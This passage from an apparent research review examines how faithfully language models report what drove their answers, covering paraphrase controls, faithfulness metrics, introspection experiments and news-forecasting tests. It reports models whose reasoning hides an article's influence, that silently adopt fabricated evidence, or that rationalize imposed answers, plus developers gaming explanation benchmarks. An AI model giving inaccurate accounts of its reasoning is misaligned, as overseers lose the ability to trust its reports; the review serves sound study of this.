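Models can be sensitive to trivial changes in wording. Repeated runs don't measure this, because they only show how much the answer varies when the prompt stays the same. Yang, Levy and colleagues (*Compared to What?*, 2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of them. Paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1% of the answers, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Without the paraphrase control, the 14.9% would look like evidence that the model was relying on gender.

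The control also has to match the size of the edit. Yang and colleagues found that paraphrases changing 5% of the words and word fragments changed 6% of the answers to one triage question, while paraphrases changing 60% changed 14% of the answers. They therefore matched each paraphrase in size to the edit under test. Using 100 patient descriptions, they tested 24 combinations of edit, question and model. Fourteen had larger effects than rerunning the same prompt, but only two of those had significantly larger effects than a matched paraphrase.

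The comparison can still detect real effects. When the question was whether the patient was male, swapping the gender changed 87% of one model's answers and 96% of another's. But a paraphrase sometimes slightly changes the meaning, which makes the control too demanding, and 100 cases is a small sample. An item may therefore have influenced the answer even if its measured effect is no larger than the control's. For an itemized account, one possible control is to add an irrelevant article of the same length as article A to the full prompt, then measure how much deleting it changes the estimate.

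A related safeguard is the test-retest floor, which is how well a model agrees with itself when nothing changes. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, used it in a study of models that grade texts. They reversed the grading scale, so that "5 = Excellent" became "1 = Excellent", converted the new grades back, and counted how often they matched the originals. They also repeated the original grading. Their measure is

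floor agreement − agreement after reversal

On one set of summaries, Gemma-4-31B matched its own earlier grades 97.7% of the time when nothing changed and 80.8% of the time after reversal, a gap of 16.9 percentage points. For gpt-5.4, the rates were 86.2% and 81.9%, a gap of about 4 points. Reversal therefore affected Gemma much more, although the two models had similar agreement rates after it. Repeats are needed even at temperature zero, which all the models used, because self-agreement was as low as 64% in one case across the study. Self-agreement can also depend on which version the tester repeats. For GPT-4o-mini, including repeats of the reversed grading reduced the gap from 25.2 to 23.4 points.

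For numerical estimates, the equivalent floor is the average absolute difference between the mean estimates of two batches of runs of the same prompt. With three runs per batch and a standard deviation of 8, it is about 5.2 points. Subtracting this floor from the average absolute shift understates the effect. A true effect of 5 points would produce an average absolute shift of about 6.7, so subtracting the floor would leave only 1.5. Using squared shifts avoids this error. On average, the squared shift equals the squared true effect plus the squared standard error, which here is 25 + 43 = 68. Subtracting 43 leaves 25, and the square root of 25 is the true effect of 5 points.

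### Scoring the account

After all this the tester has two lists of numbers, the stated weights and the measured effects. Studies compare such lists in several ways:

- Top-item match: whether the item with the largest stated weight also has the largest measured effect.
- Sign agreement: the share of items for which both lists give the same direction.
- Rank correlation: how similar the two orders are, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse.
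- Correlation: how closely the pairs of numbers follow a rising straight line, where 1 is a perfect fit.
- Slope of measured on stated weight: how much the measured effect rises, on the best-fitting line, for each extra point of stated weight.
- Mean error: the average absolute difference between stated and measured weights, in points.

With stated weights s, measured effects m, and averages s̄ and m̄, the slope is

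Σ(s − s̄)(m − m̄) / Σ(s − s̄)²

Suppose deleting each of four articles in turn gives leave-one-out effects of +10, +5, −3 and +2 points. The table shows how three possible accounts score against these effects. The rank correlation ignores direction.

| Score | Every weight doubled: +20, +10, −6, +4 | Nothing mattered: 0, 0, 0, 0 | One wrong sign: +10, +5, +3, +2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-item match | yes | no item named | yes |
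| Sign agreement | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Rank correlation | 1 | undefined | 1 |
| Correlation | 1 | undefined | 0.86 |
| Slope | 0.5 | undefined | 1.32 |
| Mean error | 5 points | 5 points | 1.5 points |

The first account passes the first four tests perfectly, though every stated weight is twice the true one. Its slope of 0.5 shows this. Its mean error also shows that something is wrong, but would be the same if every stated weight were zero. The third account has the smallest mean error and a perfect rank correlation by size, yet it lists evidence against the event as evidence for it. A slope of 1 isn't enough either, because adding 5 points to every stated weight doesn't change the slope.

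*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) defines stricter versions that compare only the top k items. One, signed rank agreement, counts an item only if it has the same position and sign in both lists. These versions are useful for long lists, but with three articles and k = 3, both lists always contain the same items, so only order and sign can differ.

Noise in the measured effects lowers most of these scores. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 5 points and the measurements have a standard error of 6.5, stated weights that match the true effects perfectly will correlate with the measured effects at only about 0.6, computed across many cases. The noise doesn't systematically change the slope when measured effects are regressed on stated weights, though it would flatten the slope of the reverse regression.

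Two older measures suit accounts that cite passages without giving weights. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for models that mark the text supporting their answers, defined them as follows, where m(x) is the model's probability for its original answer given the text x, and r is the cited part:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

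High comprehensiveness means that the model becomes less confident without the cited text. Low sufficiency is also good, because it means the cited text alone gives nearly the same confidence or more. For accounts that score every word, DeYoung and colleagues remove the top-ranked 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and average the drops in confidence. On a fact-checking dataset, comprehensiveness was 0.212 for LIME, a method that estimates each word's importance from many altered copies of the text, and 0.034 for the random rankings they used as a comparison.

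Neither measure checks the size of individual weights, and both can penalize an honest mention of opposing evidence. In the running example, the probability in the formulas is the model's estimate for the event. An account that cites only A and B has a comprehensiveness of 47 − 25 = 22 points. If it also cites C, which did lower the estimate, comprehensiveness falls to 47 − 30 = 17, and sufficiency worsens from −5 to 0. An account that cites only A has a comprehensiveness of just 2, because B reports the same news.

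Developers can also inflate both scores. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) did so with a procedure that detects edited inputs and changes the model's output on them. On a dataset about medical trials, the comprehensiveness score of random word rankings rose from 0.05 to 0.65, while the model's task performance stayed the same.

### GroupQA, a hard case

Naphade built GroupQA from 1,635 controversial yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, and 15,058 documents found on the web. Each question has about nine documents on average, split almost evenly between yes and no. For each of 200 questions, Naphade gave Llama-3.1-70B all the documents and prompted it to pick the one that "would be most impactful if removed", answering with only a number. Naphade then removed each document in turn and recorded which removal changed the probability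 of "Yes" the most.

The model named the right document on 26% of the 200 questions. Random guessing would get about 11%, and the margin of error is about 6 points, so the model did better than chance. The word "impactful" made the request vaguer than the test, because it could refer to the quality of the debate instead of the model's own probability.

The test counts an answer as wrong even if the named document was a very close second. If removing one document moves the probability by 1 point and removing another moves it by 0.9, a model that names the second is marked wrong over a difference of 0.1 points. Such near ties seem likely here, because the documents had little overall effect on Llama's average probability. The published figures for this effect disagree. The text gives an average rise of 0.074 (±0.084), while a table shows the average going from 0.681 to 0.688, a rise of 0.007.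 The larger figure may have a misplaced decimal point.

Changes in opposite directions also offset each other in the average. Naphade reports a "plasticity" of 0.0074 for Llama, defined as the average absolute change per question, yet the documents reversed 12.1% of its yes-or-no answers. Naphade expects some mismatch between probabilities and generated answers. But DeepSeek-R1-8B's reported plasticity, 0.075, is slightly smaller than the rise in its average from 0.551 to 0.629, which is impossible for an average of absolute changes over the same questions. A curve fitted to ten models' plasticity also implies a change of about 12 points for a model of Llama's size. The reported figures may therefore be averages in which rises and falls cancelled out. If so, single documents may have moved Llama more than its average suggests, and near ties would be less common. The sizes of the leave-one-out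 effects would show whether this is the case.

Llama-3.1-70B dates from July 2024 and had to answer without reasoning first, so the 26% is weak evidence of how well the best models of late 2026 would do. A fairer version of the test would repeat the removals to check how often the same document has the largest measured effect, and would report how much smaller the named document's effect was than the largest. *Would this change your answer?* avoids near ties by using only edits whose measured effect was either at least 50 percentage points or at most 15. Each question is whether an edit would change how often a model shows some behaviour by more than 30 points. A model could do well on these questions without being able to tell an article that moves an estimate by 2 points from one that moves it by 10.

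## Weights inferred from many judgments, in people and in models

A removal test examines one case at a time. Rerunning a prompt without article A shows how article A affected that forecast, but each new forecast needs its own test. Psychologists who study judgment usually work with many cases. They give a doctor or a loan officer a stack of cases, record one judgment for each, and estimate statistically how much weight the person gave each kind of evidence. They call this method policy capturing, and they call the estimated weights the judge's policy (a "judge" here is anyone who makes the judgments). The judge also states their weights directly, and the researchers compare the two sets.

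Every case must have the same features, so the method suits loan applications and patient records better than news articles. Suppose a model estimates the probability that a borrower will default from three features: debt as a percentage of income, the number of missed payments, and years in the current job. For borrower j, the researcher assumes that the model's estimate y is

yⱼ = b₀ + b₁x₁ⱼ + b₂x₂ⱼ + b₃x₃ⱼ + eⱼ

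where the x's are the three features, b₀ is a constant, the other b's are the weights, and e is whatever the formula misses. Linear regression finds the weights that make the sum of the squared misses as small as possible. If b₂ is 5, an extra missed payment raises the estimate by 5 points on average when the other features stay the same. For a choice between two options P and Q, logistic regression does the same job on the log odds:

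log odds of choosing P = Σ bᵢ(pᵢ − qᵢ)

Researchers often combine policy capturing with the lens model, which Dhami, Stewart and colleagues (2025) describe as a framework for studying people such as physicians, investors and weather forecasters. These people use the information they have, called cues, as a lens to infer something they can't observe. Regressing their judgments on the cues gives the weights they used, and regressing the actual outcomes on the same cues gives the weights that best predict those outcomes. Stated weights are faithful if they match the weights used, and accurate if they match the weights that best predict the outcomes.

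### How the comparison can go wrong

Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that a test of self-insight compares a statistical estimate of the judge's policy with the judge's own description of it. If the policy is poorly estimated or the description is poorly elicited, a judge with perfect self-knowledge can fail the test.

The choice of units can cause problems even when both go well. Suppose the loan model adds 5 points for each missed payment and half a point for each percentage point of debt. Researchers often standardize weights by measuring each feature in standard deviations. In a sample of careful borrowers, where missed payments have a standard deviation of 0.4 and debt has one of 10, the standardized weights are 2 for missed payments and 5 for debt. In a riskier sample, where missed payments have a standard deviation of 2 and debt still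 has one of 10, the weights are 10 and 5. The model applies the same rule in both samples, but its report that missed payments matter twice as much as debt is right only in the second. Asking the model for points per missed payment avoids the problem.

Features that go together are harder to deal with. If two features have a correlation of r, the standard error of each weight grows by a factor of

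1 / √(1 − r²)

If debt and missed payments have a correlation of 0.9, the standard errors of their regression weights are 2.3 times as large as they would be if the two were uncorrelated, so the researcher needs more than five times as many cases to get the same precision. With fewer cases, the regression may give most of the weight to debt in one sample and to missed payments in the next.

More cases don't help if the researcher has left out a feature the judge uses. Suppose the model ignores income but adds 6 points for each standard deviation of debt, and income and debt have a correlation of −0.5. A researcher who records income but not debt will find a weight of −3 on income, and will then mark the model wrong for correctly reporting that income had no weight. Building artificial cases in which the features vary independently prevents both problems, though some of the resulting borrowers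 will have unusual combinations of features.

Even judges who know the right rule also have trouble applying it the same way every time. In numerical judgments, random inconsistency doesn't bias the fitted weights, but it lowers their correlation with the stated weights, as noise does in a removal test. In choices, it also shrinks all the fitted weights towards zero, because someone who often chooses at random looks like someone who cares less. The ratios between one judge's weights are therefore safer to interpret than their absolute size.

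### How well people know their own weights

In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) summarize the field as showing that people have real but partial insight into their own judgment policies, and that how much they seem to have depends on how researchers measure it. They draw on Slovic and Lichtenstein's 1971 review of early research on how people use information in judgments, and on Reilly and Doherty's *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies* (1992), which returned to the question of self-insight.

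Good guessing may be one reason people get their weights partly right. Nisbett and Wilson argued in 1977 that people have limited access to the causes of their judgments and explain them with plausible theories, so their explanations are accurate only when the theory happens to be correct. The same concern applies to language models, because their training text is full of plausible theories about what matters in a loan application or a diagnosis.

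Stating a policy in numbers is an unusual task, and people might recognize their own weights without being able to state them. *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* reports a test of recognition. The researchers showed 32 British family doctors sets of policies describing how they and their contemporaries prescribed, and asked them to find their own. The doctors were no better at identifying the policies they had stated themselves than the ones the researchers had derived from their decisions. Both were recognition tasks, so the result doesn't show whether people recognize their weights better than they can state them.

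Chen, Zheng and Zhu examined a much larger set of judgments: people's scores for answers from AI models. The 1,396 participants first rated how much they cared about attributes such as factuality, creativity and safety, then scored 29,347 answers from 21 models. Among answers to the same prompt, the scores were associated at least as strongly with features the survey had never mentioned, such as length, formatting and refusal language, as with the text measures meant to capture the seven attributes under study.

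Whether people seemed to know their priorities depended on the measure. Participants who gave an attribute high priority did not favour answers that did better on the text measure of it. They did favour answers from models that other participants perceived as strong on that attribute. With only the first result, a researcher might conclude that people don't know what they want, when the text measures may simply have missed what people meant by "creative". (The second result has its own weakness, since perceptions averaged over many people may partly reflect general quality.)

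Concrete requests were more informative. Participants who had asked for shorter answers, even in earlier conversations, gave length less weight in their scores, and those who had asked for longer ones gave it more. But a typical participant had only six conversations, too few to estimate one person's weights well. Similarly, a tester may learn more by asking a language model how it weighs concrete features, such as the number of missed payments, because these are easier to vary from case to case than "the strength of the evidence".

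### Models trained on random preferences

A model's stated and fitted weights could agree merely because both reflect common sense. For example, a model will probably choose the condo with more natural light, and it will probably mention natural light when asked what it weighed, whether or not that report has any connection to the choice. Plunkett and colleagues ruled out this explanation by giving models preferences that nobody could guess.

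They made up 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of choice. Macbeth chose between condos and Thor between refrigerators. The two options always differed on the same five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and for each character the researchers drew five weights at random between −100 and +100. Macbeth was therefore as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. A character's choice was whichever option had the higher score,

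Σ ωᵢoᵢ

where ωᵢ is the weight of attribute i and oᵢ is the option's normalized value on it. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices per character, 5,000 in all. The weights themselves never appeared in the training data.

Each model then made 50 new choices for each character, and the researchers fitted a logistic regression to those choices. The fitted weights correlated with the random ones at .84 for GPT-4o and .87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the models had largely learned the preferences. Finally, the researchers asked the models to imagine making such a choice and to report only how heavily they were weighing each attribute. They asked ten times per character and averaged the answers. Each choice and report took place in a separate session, so a model could not infer the weights from its earlier choices.

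| Correlation between reported and fitted weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Random preferences, reports from the original models | .10 | −.01 |
| Random preferences, reports after training on choices | .54 | .50 |
| Random preferences, after further training on accurate reports | .74 | .75 |
| Native preferences, before training on accurate reports | .46 | .40 |
| Native preferences, after training on accurate reports | .71 | .70 |

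The first row shows whether common sense alone could produce accurate reports. The original models had no exposure to Macbeth's choices, and their reports were almost unrelated to the weights that the trained models used.

For the third row, the researchers showed the models the correct weights for 50 of the characters and tested them on the other 50, then swapped the two halves. They used the original random weights as the correct answers, even though the models had not learned them perfectly. Where a model's choices departed from those weights, the difference probably reflected some remaining common-sense preference, and the researchers didn't want to reward the model for reporting that preference.

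The last two rows cover native preferences, meaning ones the researchers had not instilled in the models. The researchers added 100 characters with new kinds of choice, such as which of two cereals Jean Valjean would prefer, and fitted the weights from 100 choices for each character. Training the models to report random weights made them considerably better at reporting these native weights.

A correlation of .54 is well above chance, but the reports are still far from accurate, because the reported and fitted weights share only about 29% of their variance. If both sets of weights were normally distributed around zero, a model with that correlation would get the direction of a weight right about 68% of the time, and one with a correlation of .74 about 77% of the time. These figures somewhat understate the models' accuracy, because weights fitted to 50 yes-or-no choices are noisy. The highest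 correlation that Plunkett and colleagues found in research on people was about .80, so after training on reports, the models came close to the best human result.

The native weights matter most in practice, since no user of a commercial model has planted its preferences. But common sense is again a possible explanation for accurate reports. The preferences a model gives a character probably resemble most people's, so it could report typical preferences and be accurate without any access to its own. Training on random weights can't have taught the model which preferences are typical, but it may have taught the model to use the scale better, which would also raise the correlation.

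### Monitoring or recall

Suppose the trained model correctly reports that Macbeth dislikes high ceilings. It may have some access to the process by which it weighs ceiling height when it chooses. Alternatively, training on Macbeth's choices may have taught it a separate fact about him, which it recalls much as it would recall that he murdered Duncan. Plunkett and colleagues say their experiments can't distinguish these explanations.

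Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, consider this experiment the best-controlled positive result of its kind but argue that it falls short of introspection in a strong sense, for which they set two conditions. The first, privileged access, requires the report to depend on internal states that nobody could recover from the input alone. The second requires the report to come from a representation of the model's own processing, beyond the representations the model uses to do the task. The experiment's random weights and separate sessions deal well with the first condition, but the second remains open because the model may have retrieved a stored description of itself. The researchers add that the experiment concerns lasting traits, whereas introspection on a decision would be about what happened in that decision.

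Singh and colleagues have reason to be cautious. In earlier experiments at Anthropic, researchers altered a model's internal activity to "inject" a concept, and the model sometimes noticed. Singh and colleagues repeated this with open models and added a condition in which they left the model's internal activity alone but told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with some topic. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported an injection there too. The models could not tell the two kinds of manipulation apart even when offered a separate answer for manipulation through the prompt, so they may have noticed only that something was unusual.

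Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, propose a practical standard under which a model introspects if its method of learning about its own states is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same computation or less. They had four models write a sentence and then judge whether their own temperature setting was high or low. Models nearly always answered "high" after writing a "crazy" sentence, and they answered "low" after writing a factual one, almost regardless of the actual setting. No model gained an advantage from judging its own sentences instead of another model's.

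The models trained by Plunkett and colleagues don't clearly pass this standard either. An outsider can ask the model for ten of Macbeth's choices, subtract the attributes of each rejected option from those of the chosen one, and add up the ten differences for each of the five attributes. If the choices follow the weights exactly and the attributes are independent and normally distributed, the five totals correlate with the true weights at about .75. Averages of ten of the model's own reports correlate less well than that before the models were trained to report their weights, and roughly as well afterwards. Singh and colleagues also note that an observer who can sample the model's choices can estimate its weights.

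Even to a user who only wants to know the weights, the source of the report matters once the model's behaviour changes, because a recalled fact can go out of date. *Introspective Coupling* tests what happens after such a change. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to answer questions such as how its answer would change if a hint were removed, using its behaviour before this training as the answer key. They also penalized it for departing from that earlier behaviour, but it still departed somewhat, so on some questions the answer key no longer described what the model did.

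The model's explanations fitted its new behaviour better than its old behaviour. If it had only memorized the key, they would have fitted the old behaviour best. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation agreed with the new behaviour 79% of the time for hints in multiple-choice questions, 82% for moral judgments of people's stories on Reddit, and 63% for refusals of requests. Without the penalty, the model's behaviour drifted further, and its explanations fitted the old behaviour better than the new.

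The researchers then replaced the answer key with one based on a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, whose correct explanations agreed with Qwen's on only 53% of questions. Qwen still explained itself better than it explained Llama, although its accuracy about itself fell from 88% to 69%.

They also copied internal activity from one run of the model into another, one layer and word position at a time. Copies that shifted the answer tended to shift the explanation too, with a correlation of .89 across positions, compared with .527 in the model trained without the penalty. This suggests that the explanations came to rely on much of the same computation as the answers, which is hard to reconcile with a stored self-description.

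It is still not introspection in Singh and colleagues' sense, because a model might work out what it would answer without the hint and report the result. Discussing earlier work by Binder and colleagues, they accept that such self-simulation involves privileged access, but they do not think it involves representing the model's own processing. Simulation would be enough for an itemized account. A model that could correctly simulate its forecast without article A could subtract that from its actual forecast and report the leave-one-out effect. The experiment does not show whether a model can do this for a shift of 2 points, since it covered changes from one answer to another and tested each model only on the kind of cue it had trained on.

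### Stated directions for loan features

In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) compared models' explanations with the measured influence of each feature on their estimates, using real loans from the lending platform LendingClub. Three small open models estimated the probability that a borrower would repay in full, given 21 features. The researchers estimated every feature's Shapley value for 250 loans, which took about 440 model calls per loan, or 110,000 per model. In separate prompts, they asked each model whether each feature would affect the application positively, negatively or not at all, but not how large the effect would be.

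The detailed comparison covers two features: the sub-grade, which is LendingClub's risk rating from A1 (safest) to G5, and the ratio of debt to income. For the sub-grade, the stated directions matched the Shapley values for all three models. All three models called the effect of the debt ratio negative, but in Gemma-2-9B's estimates a high ratio appeared to raise the predicted chance of repayment. Gemma may have correctly described how lenders view debt, because the question asked about "the application" and not about the model's own estimate, a weakness discussed earlier.

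Correlated features also make the weights in the loan data hard to interpret. In LightGBM, a conventional statistical model that the researchers trained on the same data, sub-grade had an average influence of 0.062 and grade had 0.013. In Gemma, the figures were 0.046 and 0.079. A loan's sub-grade determines its grade (every B3 loan has grade B), so how a model divides its reliance between the two tells us little.

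Higher interest rates raised LightGBM's predicted chance of repayment and lowered that of all three language models. LightGBM's direction looks backwards, since lenders charge risky borrowers more. This may be because sub-grade had already accounted for the risk, and the positive effect is what remained of the interest rate's influence.

### From an average weight to a single case

Gemma's single answer, "negative", covered borrowers at every level of debt, so it cannot be right for all of them if the effect changes sign as debt increases. Fitted weights have the same limitation because they average over cases.

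Suppose the loan model adds 10 points for each missed payment if the borrower has been in their job for less than a year, and adds nothing otherwise. If half the borrowers are new to their jobs, and missed payments are equally common in both halves, the regression finds a weight of 5 points per missed payment. A model that reports 5 points matches the regression and is right on average, but its itemized account will be wrong for every borrower who has missed a payment. For a borrower with two missed payments, the account will list +10, when the true effect was either 20 points or none.

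A weight also differs from a contribution. In the linear formula, a feature's contribution to one estimate, compared with an average case, is

bᵢ(xᵢ − x̄ᵢ)

where x̄ᵢ is the feature's average. A borrower with an average amount of debt gets no points from debt, however heavily the model weighs it. An itemized account lists contributions, so the tester has to multiply fitted weights by the facts of the case before comparing them with the list, and has to use the same reference point as the model did.

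The reverse mistake is to judge an account of one decision by a formula that describes many. Freedman and Toni had models name the attribute that mattered most to a choice, and used a formula fitted to the model's earlier decisions to determine the correct answer. Some of the mismatches may be choices that the formula got wrong.

A researcher can add terms to the regression for pairs of features. In the example, a term combining missed payments with time in the job would reveal the pattern. But the 21 features of the LendingClub loans form 210 pairs, and the researcher needs enough cases to estimate a term for each. Someone who cares about only one borrower can more quickly delete the missed payments from that borrower's file and run the model again to see how the estimate changes.

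## Which news articles move a forecast

Sarfati and colleagues ran this kind of test on news forecasts in July 2026, deleting one article at a time and rerunning the model. They mainly tested Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters that Eternis trained for forecasting. The questions came from the OpenForesight collection, and each came with up to five news articles. One question was which court would hold a rapper's first hearing on a terrorism charge. The model reasons in writing, gives a short answer such as "Westminster Magistrates' Court", and states how likely that answer is to be right.

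The model doesn't list how far each article moved its number, so Sarfati and colleagues deleted articles and compared how much the stated probability changed with how much the chain of thought changed. They followed the perturbation framework of Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva's *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness* (2026), in which the researcher changes the prompt and measures several responses to the same change. If deleting an article moves the forecast a lot, a faithful chain of thought should visibly change too.

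### Deleting real articles

The researchers took 354 questions that had at least one article and deleted one article at a time, renumbering the rest. This gave 1,303 comparisons. They ran every version of the prompt three times and averaged the stated probabilities. They then took the absolute difference between the average without the article and the average for the full prompt.

A change in text is harder to measure, because the model writes different reasoning on every run. The researchers scored the similarity of two texts by averaging two measures. One, the Jaccard score, is the number of different words that appear in both texts divided by the number that appear in either. The other compares the texts as sequences of characters. They then calculated

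change in reasoning = S(full, full) − S(full, reduced)

Here S(full, full) is the average similarity among the three texts the model wrote with all the articles, and S(full, reduced) is the average similarity between those texts and the ones it wrote without the deleted article. A score of zero means the deletion changed the text no more than a rerun would.

The change in the forecast and the change in the reasoning had a rank correlation of only 0.215. Of the 1,303 deletions, 460 moved the stated probability by more than 5 points. In 107 of these (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it would in a rerun. Sarfati and colleagues call this stealth influence.

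The similarity score depends more on wording than on meaning. "The court will probably approve the merger" and "The court will probably block the merger" have a Jaccard score of 0.71. The first sentence and "Judges are likely to clear the deal" score only 0.08, though they express the same prediction. A model could therefore reverse its conclusion by changing a few words, and its reasoning could still count as unchanged. The score can also register changes that don't matter. If a model summarizes every article in turn, removing any article will change its text, whether or not that article affected the forecast. This lowers the correlation even if the model's reports are accurate.

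*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) tests text classifiers more directly by inserting a word into the input, recording whether the explanation mentions that word, and correlating the mentions with the change in the model's prediction. Sarfati and colleagues also recorded whether the reasoning cited the deleted article by name or title, but the 23% figure comes from the similarity score alone.

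Even a perfect measure of text would not test a numerical weight, because it could show that the reasoning depended on article A but not whether the model would have credited A with 2 points or 20.

The stated probability can miss an article's effect because it refers to whichever answer the model gave. If deleting an article changes the answer from one court to another, and the model is 60% confident each time, the recorded change is zero even though the article determined the answer.

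### Noise near the 5-point threshold

Three runs per prompt leave a lot of noise in the averages. With the standard deviation of 8 points assumed earlier, about 44% of deletions that had no effect would still appear to move the forecast by more than 5 points. In the study, 35% of all deletions did. A standard deviation of 6.6 points would be enough to produce that many by chance, while one of 3 points would produce only about 50 of the 460. (These figures assume normally distributed errors.)

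Sarfati and colleagues expected shifts in the forecast to stand out from ordinary sampling variation, and they ran the original prompts through the same pipeline as the edited ones. But they report a noise comparison only for the reasoning text, not for the forecast probability.

Results from another small forecaster suggest that the noise could be large. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) ran the same forecasting pipeline, built on Qwen2.5-7B, twice without changing anything. The forecasts from the two runs differed by 6 points on average, although each was the median of five samples. The pipeline writes its own search queries and summaries, so it is probably noisier than a model rereading a fixed set of articles.

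Noise in the forecast makes the model look less faithful than it is, because if the forecast moved by chance, the article had no influence and the reasoning should not change. Noise in the text score can have the opposite effect, because when deleting an article doesn't affect the reasoning, the score will still be above zero about half the time, and the study will count the reasoning as changed. The 23% could therefore be too high or too low.

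The 843 deletions that moved the forecast by 5 points or less are also ambiguous, because other articles may have carried the same news as the deleted one. In question answering, *Jevidence* (2026) found that leave-one-out scores identify the right passage only when a single passage moves the answer.

### Adding a false article

In the test mentioned earlier, Sarfati and colleagues had Claude Sonnet write one fabricated article for each of 489 questions. They used the same model to check whether the forecaster's reasoning cited the false evidence and whether it accepted, weighed or rejected that evidence.

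| | Reasoning mentioned the article | Reasoning did not mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Model adopted the false evidence | 81.2% | 2.5% |
| Model did not adopt it | 14.7% | 1.6% |

The model adopted the evidence silently on only 12 questions, meaning that none of the three completions cited the article. This count slightly understates how often a user would see silent adoption, because one completion may omit the article when another cites it. Among individual completions that adopted the evidence, 46 of 1,227 (3.8%) did not mention it.

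The rates of silence about real articles (23%) and fake ones (about 3%) aren't directly comparable as measures of how often the model hides an article's influence. As the researchers point out, the first is a share of the 460 deletions that moved the forecast, while the second is a share of the 409 questions on which the model adopted the false evidence. The criteria also differ: silence meant that the wording hadn't changed more than usual after a deletion, or that a judge found no mention of the article after an insertion. In addition, Claude wrote each false article to mislead the forecaster on that question, while many real ones were probably background that a model could use without remark.

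Newer models are just as open about relying on false evidence. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, placed a fabricated article at the top of the context for forecasters built on GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash, and had Gemini 3.7 Flash judge all the rationales, including its own. When the forecasters searched the news once and made one forecast, they gave the invented event as the reason in 95% of rationales and questioned whether it had happened in only 6%.

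The same forecasts show that a stated reason gives little information about the size of an article's effect. The article changed the decision (up, down, or too small a move to act on) in 60% of them. In at least 35%, the rationale rested on an event that had not changed the decision. Those rationales could still be faithful, since an article can push a predicted return from 0.5% to 1.5% without changing "up". Unlike a named reason, a list of points could distinguish an article that moved the predicted return without changing the decision from one that didn't move it at all.

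As a control, Zhang and Stadie replaced the fabricated article with a genuine one that the system had not retrieved. On stock questions, the genuine article changed 22% of decisions and moved the predicted return by a median of 0.2 points, compared with 64% and 1.0 points for the fabricated article. Simply rerunning a system that searches once changed 18% of decisions. Fabricated articles therefore produce large effects to test against, but most of the ordinary articles a model lists will have effects close to the variation between reruns.

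The models also described evidence that their numbers didn't reflect. When two fabricated articles argued for opposite directions, 83% of the rationales noted the conflict, but none of the 614 hedged on the direction. With both articles present, 31% of forecasts were too small to act on, compared with 68% with neither. An itemized account of such a forecast might list two large weights that nearly cancel and so can't explain the confident estimate.

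### A probe inside the model

Sarfati and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input, to predict whether the forecaster's answer would turn out to be right. They then deleted or inserted an article and compared the change in the probe's prediction with the change in the stated probability. Over all 1,792 cases, the sizes of the two changes had a rank correlation of 0.565, and their directions matched 83.6% of the time.

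The probe, which Sarfati and colleagues call a lie detector for reasoning, also moved in the 107 cases where the reasoning had not changed. It moved in the same direction as the forecast in 78.5% of these cases, and by 6.5 points on average across all of them. In cases where the reasoning did change and the forecast had moved by almost the same amount, the probe moved by 8.8 points.

That name is too strong. The model computes its stated probability from its internal activity, so something in that activity has to change when the probability does. The probe and the stated probability both estimate the chance that the answer is right, while the text score measures only how much the wording differs. The comparison between 0.565 and 0.215 is also uneven, because the probe's figure includes the 489 insertions, which often have large effects, and the text's figure covers only deletions.

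The probe doesn't solve the problem of noise either. The researchers' main probe is applied late in the model's reasoning. If this one is too, then a run whose reasoning happens to become more optimistic would raise both the probe's prediction and the stated probability, even if deleting the article had no effect.

The probe does provide evidence that the reasoning text is incomplete, since a researcher with access to the model's internal activity can detect some changes that a reader of the reasoning would miss. Clients of commercial models don't have that access. The probe also gives only one overall prediction, so finding how many points belong to each article still requires deleting each one separately.

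### Forecasts that come before the reasoning

Sarfati and colleagues used a larger model, Eternis-Forecaster 32B, to test how much a forecast depends on the written reasoning. They ran each question ten times normally and ten times with an empty reasoning section, which forced the model to answer immediately, then compared the forecasts.

Average confidence was almost the same with and without reasoning. The rank correlation across questions was 0.90 on the main test set, and 0.87 and 0.78 on two sets of questions drawn from Al Jazeera. The forced answer, given without reasoning, matched the most common ordinary answer on 67% of the main questions. Some of the remaining third would probably have changed on a rerun, since even at the lowest temperature tested, only 66% of the 8B model's runs gave a question's most common answer. Reasoning raised accuracy by 1.9 percentage points. When the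 forced answer was wrong, the model corrected it after reasoning in 4% of cases and gave the same wrong answer in 72%.

The 8B model used for the deletions seems to work similarly. A probe that read the model's activity at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one about 76% of the time. The probability the model stated after reasoning did no better.

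These results make it unlikely that the chain of thought produces most of the forecast. The articles could still produce it, because the model processes them before it writes anything. An itemized account describes how the articles influenced the forecast, so it could be correct even if the chain of thought had no effect on the number.

Whether the account is a rationalization depends on how the model arrives at the weights it lists. When it writes them, it can draw on the articles, which are still in its context, and on the internal activity it computed while reading them. It might use that activity to report which article moved the estimate, or it might look at the articles and the finished number, as any reader could, and write weights that would explain the number. By pushing models towards wrong answers, Cox and colleagues showed that models can write reasons to fit an answer imposed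 on them.

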